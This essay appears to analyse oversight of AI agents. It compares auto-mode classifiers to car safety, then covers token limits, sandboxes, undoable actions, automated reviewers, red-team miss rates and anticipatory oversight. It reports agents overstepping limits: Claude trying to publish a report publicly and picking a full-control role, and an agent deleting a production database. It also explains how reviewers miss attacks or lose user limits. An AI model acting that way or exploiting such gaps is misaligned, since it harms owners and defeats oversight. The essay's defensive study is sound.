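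Hightower's evidence about driving is weaker than he suggests. Tesla's crash figures for Full Self-Driving include the work of a supervising driver, so they cannot show that the software does better alone. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) notes that "self-driving" used to blur driver assistance with high autonomy, and that SAE created its levels in response. Level 4 cars would be a better comparison, because *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) defines them as never relying on the user to step in. But people dispute their record too. The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* calls self-driving cars far safer than human drivers, while Bloomberg concludes that we don't know whether they are safer.

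Auto mode's classifier is also more like automatic emergency braking than self-driving software, because Claude chooses the commands and the classifier stops some of them. Intentful's *Tech History* points out that emergency braking never had a human in the loop, because it has to act within a few hundred milliseconds, and that SAE's levels exclude it. This comparison is more favorable to auto mode than Hightower's, since the insurance institute's studies found large benefits from emergency features. But those features backed up a driver who still controlled the car, whereas auto mode takes over most of the reviewing.

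Mistaken interventions also do less harm in software. IEEE Spectrum describes phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason and may cause a rear-end collision. When Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocks a command, Claude usually finds another way or asks the user. The payroll company Gusto sees at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. A car that braked needlessly that often would be intolerable, so a developer can make a classifier much more cautious than a carmaker can make its brakes.

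Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers is fair because people have to travel somehow. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* calls the human driver "the control group". In Anthropic's experiment on auto mode, the control group was people answering a stream of permission prompts, which few of them did well. A company choosing how to run an agent has other options, such as denying it access to production. Doing better than a tired reviewer shows that auto mode improves on constant prompts, which may well be a good reason to switch, but it does not show that the agent should have that access at all.

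Skeptic also argues that one software update can correct a mistake across thousands of cars, while a human driver may not learn from it. This applies to classifiers as well. When Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, Anthropic used the results to reduce the share of attacks that auto mode missed from 12% to 7%. But while human reviewers tend to make different mistakes from one another, a shared classifier has the same weaknesses for every customer. An attacker who finds one can use it against all of them until the developer fixes it.

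Hightower himself warns that the classifier "is not a policy". He says that if a company's written safeguard is that a developer approves each action, the company loses that safeguard when auto mode becomes the default. The company may still be safer than before, but it would have to change either the setting or what it tells its customers.

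## Limited permissions, reversible actions and automated reviewers

A company that stops asking developers to approve each action needs some other protection. It can limit what the agent can do, make mistakes easier to undo, or have another AI model review the actions. Each measure still leaves some work for a person, but usually work that can be done without hurrying.

### Narrow tokens, test environments and spending limits

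An agent's access token determines what it can do in an outside account, so the simplest limit is a narrower token. An agent that summarises a mailbox needs to read messages, but not send or delete them. If its token allows only reading, the mail server will refuse all other requests, including those that result from a prompt injection, without anyone having to notice them and react in time. PocketOS's agent, by contrast, could delete a production database because the token it found gave access to the whole account.

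Read access can do harm too. An agent that can read confidential mail and post to an outside website can leak the mail, even if neither permission looks dangerous alone. The owner therefore has to consider permissions together, which gets harder with every app she connects. Limiting each token to one task and having it expire when the task ends helps, but she then has to grant access again for the next task. Someone who does this ten times a day may well issue one broad token instead.

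Developers can also run an agent in an isolated test environment, or sandbox, which holds copies of the files and data and has no route to the live ones. The isolation has to cover both files and the network, because a gap in either can let the agent damage live systems. A sandbox suits a coding agent, since a person can inspect the finished work before it goes live. It is much less useful for an agent that answers customers, because that agent has to communicate with people outside the sandbox.

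A spending limit puts a ceiling on financial loss, provided it applies to a period of time:

worst-case loss = limit per period × number of periods before someone notices

If an agent can spend up to $100 a week and its owner reads only her monthly statement, it can spend at most about $400 before she sees the charges. A limit on each purchase doesn't cap the total unless the number of purchases is also limited. Spending limits also don't prevent other kinds of harm. ChatGPT Wallet hides the card number from the merchant, but Financial Express reports that a Dot automatically gives the merchant the buyer's shipping address and contact details. A dishonest shop could therefore learn where a customer lives even if her spending limit is low.

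### Delays, drafts, version history and backups

A delay before an action takes effect gives people that much longer to stop it. Railway's 48-hour delay before a deletion becomes final would have given PocketOS plenty of time, since its founder knew about the deletion within minutes. It would help less at a company that checks its databases once a week. If a deletion is equally likely at any time, the chance that the next weekly check falls within 48 hours is two in seven, or about 29%. A warning email would improve those odds if somebody read it, but nobody at Knight Capital read the warning emails sent there.

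The agent can leave the email to Maria in the drafts folder, which delays it until the user sends it. If the agent has no permission to send, the mail server enforces this as an approval gate. As with other approval gates, the user can approve actions without checking them, for example by sending 40 drafts without reading them.

If an agent does damage, a user can restore yesterday's document from its version history, or a whole database from a backup. The agent's token should not give it access to the backup, since otherwise one bad command may delete both the data and the copy. Restoring a backup loses everything added since it was made, so a company that makes one each night can lose up to a day's work.

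All of this still depends on someone discovering the mistake. *Complete delegation* (thesephist, 2024) describes a home-made chatbot that edits the author's records without asking. The only safeguard is that it adds data and never overwrites any, so it could cause "massive data chaos" but no loss. The author at first checked the database by hand after each request, but stopped after a few hours of good results. If something went wrong, the old data would still be there, but the author might not look for it until months later.

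### Which actions software can undo

Researchers have started to define reversibility more precisely, and several papers, including *Can You Undo It?* (2026), sort agents' actions into classes. *Revisable by Design* (2026) uses a strict definition, in which an action *a* is reversible if another action, *a*⁻¹, can then return the world to exactly the state it was in before *a*. Archiving a message is reversible under this definition because moving it back to the inbox restores the original state, but sending a message is not.

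The paper also distinguishes an agent's context from the state of the world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can reverse only some changes to the world. For example, if a developer rolls an agent back to before it emailed Maria, the agent loses its record of the email, but Maria still has the email and the agent may send her another.

When an action can't be exactly reversed, software can sometimes compensate for it. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, describes a system called SagaLLM that prepares a compensating action for each step in advance. If the task fails halfway, it runs those actions in reverse order. For example, if an agent books a flight and then can't find a hotel, the system cancels the flight. Compensation can still leave a loss, since the airline may keep a fee, and it can't make a leaked password secret again.

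Rollback features are rare in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works (about 6%) offered any way to roll back. Undoing outside effects such as payments or deletions was rarer still. This doesn't show that commercial products lack undo buttons, which many office programs had long before agents existed. But an agent that works across several services can usually undo only what each service allows.

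*Parallax* (2026) sensibly proposes that software save enough information before any destructive action to restore the previous state, and that people approve irreversible actions that affect outside systems, such as sending emails. People would then review far fewer actions than if they had to approve everything the agent does, although an agent that only sends emails would still need approval for every email.

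### What each measure does for the safety argument

The argument that a person can always stop the system assumes that the person (1) can halt it, (2) will notice trouble, (3) will act in time, and (4) will prevent most of the harm by halting it.

| Measure | Premise it helps | What it leaves to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only or single-task token | 2 and 3 become unnecessary for the actions it rules out | Choosing the permissions and watching what they still allow |
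| Isolated test environment | 4, because damage stays in the copy | Deciding what goes live |
| Spending limit | 4, because the loss has a ceiling | Noticing bad purchases below the limit |
| Delay | 3 | Noticing before the delay ends |
| Draft | 3 | Reading the draft before sending it |
| Version history | 4, because stopping late costs less | Noticing while the old version still exists |
| Separate backup | 4, for the same reason | Keeping it recent and testing that it works |
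| Automated reviewer | 2 and 3 | Deciding the cases it passes on and catching what it misses |

None of the measures strengthens premise 1, which was already the safest. Only the automated reviewer helps anyone notice trouble in an action that the agent is allowed to take. Limits and backups make noticing late much less harmful, but even with a perfect backup, an agent can corrupt records for weeks if nobody looks at them.

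### How automated reviewers work

An automated reviewer is a second AI model that checks each action the agent proposes before other software runs it. It lets routine actions through and blocks risky ones or passes them to a person. It can check actions at any hour, and boredom doesn't affect its reviews as it can a human's.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's auto mode applies fixed rules first. The software refuses any action that a user's rule forbids, without sending it to the automated reviewer. Most reading and most edits inside the project folder also go ahead without review. The reviewer checks nearly everything else, and by default it blocks actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to live systems and sending sensitive data outside. If the reviewer fails to return a verdict, the software denies the action.

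In Claude Code, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the contents of web pages and files. Text planted in a web page therefore can't reach the reviewer directly. This is a clear advantage over a human reviewer, who may read the same page as the agent and believe it. However, the automated reviewer has less information about why the agent proposed an action.

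Two examples from Anthropic's own offices show what a reviewer can add to fixed limits. In one, when a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account. The reviewer stopped both actions. A rule could have covered either case, but only if someone had anticipated it.

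### When Claude Code returns to manual approval

Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, which is a reasonable use of a person's attention. A request after three consecutive blocks is much more likely to need careful review than the hundredth routine prompt of the day. However, auto mode resumes once the user approves the action, so a careless approval does as much harm here as anywhere else.

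The rule also assumes there is a user to ask. Anthropic explains that in an unattended run with no way to show a prompt, the blocked action still doesn't happen, but Claude carries on working. This is safer than letting the action through, but it leaves out the human check in the sessions where nobody is watching.

Auto mode also reduces human involvement by encouraging Claude to keep going without stopping for clarifying questions, though Claude still asks when the user's request calls for it. In its research on autonomy, Anthropic had treated such questions as an important form of oversight. An automated reviewer can block a destructive command, but it is a poor substitute for asking the user which of two customers named Maria they meant.

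Users can add limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the reviewer will block actions that break them. But the reviewer rereads the conversation at each check, so it can lose a limit if the software condenses the earlier messages. Summer Yue believed this had happened to her instruction in OpenClaw. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a hard guarantee to write a rule forbidding the action, because such rules apply in every mode.

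### What the tests of auto mode establish

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the reviewer did far better than people answering prompts. Apollo Research spent two weeks adding synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions. The reviewer's miss rate against these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but this result is harder to interpret because Apollo shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the reviewer against them.

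Part of the retest used attacks that Anthropic had never received, so memorising Apollo's examples cannot fully explain the improvement. Among these attacks, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed but began to miss about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had originally missed 12 of every 100 attacks, it would now catch six of those but miss nearly two others, leaving about eight misses. Updating a reviewer can therefore make it miss attacks it used to catch even when it catches more overall, which is a good reason to repeat the whole test after each update.

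The 7% figure comes from attacks that Apollo designed to find weaknesses and that Anthropic describes as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. It therefore does not measure the share of dangerous actions that get through in ordinary use. The 93% figure is not reassuring either, since a real attacker can try more than once.

In another test, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence of how well the reviewer catches attacks that the models don't resist themselves.

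Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves, to use auto mode only for tasks whose general direction they trust, and not to let it replace review of sensitive operations. Some users seem to work this way already. Vorwerck describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own coding and often has three or four sessions running. When Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he turns auto mode off and checks each review himself. He decides based on who would bear the consequences of a mistake, which is probably easier to apply than a list of dangerous commands.

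### AI supervisors in ReplayRCA

A reviewer that can only block actions can prevent a bad refund but can't issue the right one. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested AI supervisors that could replace an action, using a simulated online shop where AI agents handled late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. The supervisor followed a recording of an agent's work and decided, before each irreversible action such as a refund, order cancellation or email, whether to let it proceed. It could substitute an action of its own once per run, and it wasn't told whether the run would fail.

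To measure the effect, the software restored the shop to its state just before the intervention and let the same agent continue five times from there. It did the same with the agent's original action. Canale and Soulis then calculated:

gain = success rate with the supervisor's action − success rate with the agent's original action

If the agent succeeded in four of five attempts with the new action and one of five with the old, the gain was 60 percentage points. Subtracting the old action's success rate matters because an agent sometimes recovers by itself, and a supervisor shouldn't get credit for that.

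Each of five supervisors watched 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it intervened (of 62) | Average gain on failing runs | False alarms on successful runs (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 45.5 points | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 43.5 points | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 35.5 points | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 32.9 points | 8 |
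| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 30.6 points | 3 |

The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run, but even with the best supervisor, about half of those tasks still ended up unfinished or wrong. Recognising that a run needed help was evidently easier than knowing how to fix it. Some failures may also have involved several mistakes, which one replacement action could not repair.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, performed about as well as the leading model. This is encouraging because a supervisor has to run before every irreversible action, which would be expensive with a large model. Neither a model's size nor its skill at explaining failures afterwards predicted much about its usefulness here. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points when it could study the whole failed run and choose where to intervene, but only 30.6 when it had to act during the run. Its live interventions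 tended to come early and make the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. Canale and Soulis compared four models this way, and only Sol showed a clear gap between the two conditions.

False alarms did almost no harm in the simulation, because the agent usually completed its task anyway. They would matter more if a person had to review each one. Suppose ten of 1,000 runs were going to fail, and the supervisor raised false alarms in 8% of the others, as Gemini did. It would interrupt about 79 good runs and nine or ten bad ones. About eight in nine alarms would be false, so the person reviewing them might soon start dismissing them all.

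There are good reasons not to apply the scores to a real company. The agents were small models, and the failures were ones they tended to repeat. None of the mistakes was deliberate, so ReplayRCA doesn't show how the supervisors would handle an attacker. It also didn't compare them with human supervisors. But measuring what a reviewer's decisions change is a fair way to test it, and a company with a good simulation of its own systems could test its staff the same way.

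### Setting the rules and leaving

When an agent has narrow permissions and an automated reviewer, a person may have little to do while it works. Whether she is still overseeing the agent depends on what she does before and afterwards.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that much of the work of oversight should be done before an agent acts. Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. She gains little from the agent if she approves each item, but she may miss what matters to her if she looks only at overall figures. They propose "anticipatory oversight", in which she sets out in advance the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh in unclear cases, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. She later inspects what it did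 and revises these instructions.

Their best argument concerns harms that no single approval would reveal. Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a good reason. Most are with students, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader cares about supervising her students, but she would probably have approved every one of those refusals. A person reviewing the whole week's work can see this pattern more easily than a person answering one prompt at a time.

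This fits the philosophical test of tracking, which requires a system's behaviour to change when the relevant people's reasons change. Baum and colleagues apply the test to long-term commitments, such as looking after students, as well as to immediate intentions. On their account, someone who writes rules and never returns is not exercising anticipatory oversight, because nobody inspects the results or corrects the rules. Someone who leaves for the afternoon and comes back to check may be exercising it, and the head of the letting agency oversees her staff in much the same way.

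However, their other example shows a limit of reviewing patterns after the fact. The agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each time for a plausible reason. A review at the end of the week would reveal this, but the manuscript would already have been shared. Reviewing patterns works well for harms that build up slowly and can be corrected, such as the neglect of students. For irreversible actions, the rule has to be correct before the agent acts, or the agent has to stop and ask.

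Baum and colleagues largely accept the objection that rules cannot foresee every case. A fact that counts in favour of an action in one situation can count against it in another. For instance, the leader might let her agent decline unsolicited media requests but make an exception for one from an old collaborator who now writes as a journalist. A longer rule could include that exception but would miss the next one. They therefore want people to keep revising the rules, and they want triggers that return unfamiliar cases to a person.

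Those triggers work only if something recognises that a case is unfamiliar. An agent that mistakes the collaborator for a stranger will confidently apply the ordinary rule. Automated reviewers help, but they can make the same mistake. Another concern is that people in Yan's experiment on standing policies mostly put decisions off when they could have written rules in advance.

The objection applies only partly to limits on permissions. A token that doesn't allow sending blocks harmful emails that nobody anticipated, because it doesn't depend on recognising them, but it also blocks useful ones. Owners can accept that drawback where a mistake would be permanent and leave finer judgements to rules they can correct later.

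Baum and colleagues warn that anticipatory oversight, with its documented rules and regular inspections, may also create an illusion of control, and that an overseer without proper tools and time will fail even if the software is sound. They would hold her answerable for harm within her role even when she was not at fault, meaning that she owes those affected an explanation, not that she is to blame. They conclude that the owner of a high-risk agent should not deploy it until someone can meet the conditions for effective oversight. They consider their approach compatible with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, though the overseer would still need a way to intervene while the system runs.

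### Letting an agent earn its autonomy

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, recommends that people make decisions at defined points in an agent's work, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. The agent's owner can relax the approval requirements as the agent proves reliable, but should not give it autonomy by default.

This is a clear improvement on a single switch between approving everything and approving nothing, but it is hard to decide what counts as proof. A common statistical rule is that if nothing has gone wrong in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. An agent that has made 1,000 payments without a serious error could still make one serious error in every 333 payments, or about one a week at 50 payments a day.

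Even this assumes that the next payments will resemble the last thousand. Yue's agent had behaved well for weeks on a small inbox before it failed on a large one, and an attacker will look for conditions that the agent hasn't met. A good record is most useful when the owner applies it only to the same kind of task. Six months of filing receipts correctly justifies letting an agent file receipts without asking, but it is little evidence that the agent should be allowed to send money. For rare and irreversible actions, there may never be enough experience to justify removing human approval.

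### The cost of review and the pressure to remove it

Much of the value of limits and automated reviewers is that they can reduce the number of prompts a person has to review, which leaves time to review the important ones carefully. A developer who spends 15 seconds on each of 200 prompts a day loses 50 minutes and probably learns very little from any of them. Spending three minutes on each of five important prompts would take 15 minutes.

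In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman (2023) suggested building AI systems that must get a person's approval before any consequential action, such as a large transaction or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "Okay", and the AI might have to teach her the background and even quiz her. If this took 20 minutes, a manager could do it once or twice a day, but 200 decisions would take nearly 67 hours.

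Schulman expected a lot of pressure to drop the requirement for human approval. AI systems decide faster than people, so companies would have strong economic reasons to give them more authority, and perhaps eventually to let them run whole firms. He also worried that regulators might require human approval to protect jobs, as he thought had happened with conductors on the New York subway, and so lose much of the benefit of AI.

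In a May 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the competitive argument to Schulman. If every other part of a firm becomes ten times more efficient, the human step becomes the bottleneck. A firm that keeps people in the loop will lose to one that doesn't, and the same may be true of countries. Patel compared this to Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the part of a job that doesn't get faster limits how fast the whole job can become.

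Suppose a job takes ten hours of work and one hour of human review. If an agent does the work ten times faster, the job takes two hours with the review and one hour without it, so a firm that skips the review is twice as fast as a rival that keeps it. If the agent is 100 times faster, the job takes 66 minutes with the review and six without, so the firm that skips it is 11 times as fast. The speed advantage of skipping review therefore grows as agents get faster, even if the review itself takes no longer.

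Schulman replied that if such firms did win, governments would need to forbid companies from running without human involvement. He admitted that this would require agreement among all countries, or among all the companies that provide the models. Patel pointed out that someone would also have to define which processes are important and monitor every firm. These are serious obstacles, and a rule that only careful companies follow would put those companies at a disadvantage.

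But the argument assumes that removing people makes a firm more competitive, and competitiveness depends on more than speed. Schulman suggested that AI-run firms might do better most of the time but occasionally fail very badly. If skipping review saves a company $1,000 a day but causes a $1 million loss once every two years, the company loses more than it saves. It may still skip review, because the savings appear immediately and the loss may fall on its customers or a later manager. Schulman noted that liability can correct this by making the firm pay for the harm.

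Competition also gives companies reasons to skip the safeguards that replace human approval. One broad token is quicker to set up than ten narrow ones, delaying actions makes customers wait, and inspecting last week's work brings in no revenue. But unlike constant approval, most of these safeguards cost little once they are in place, so a company under pressure is more likely to keep a nightly backup and a spending limit than to keep paying an employee to read every refund.
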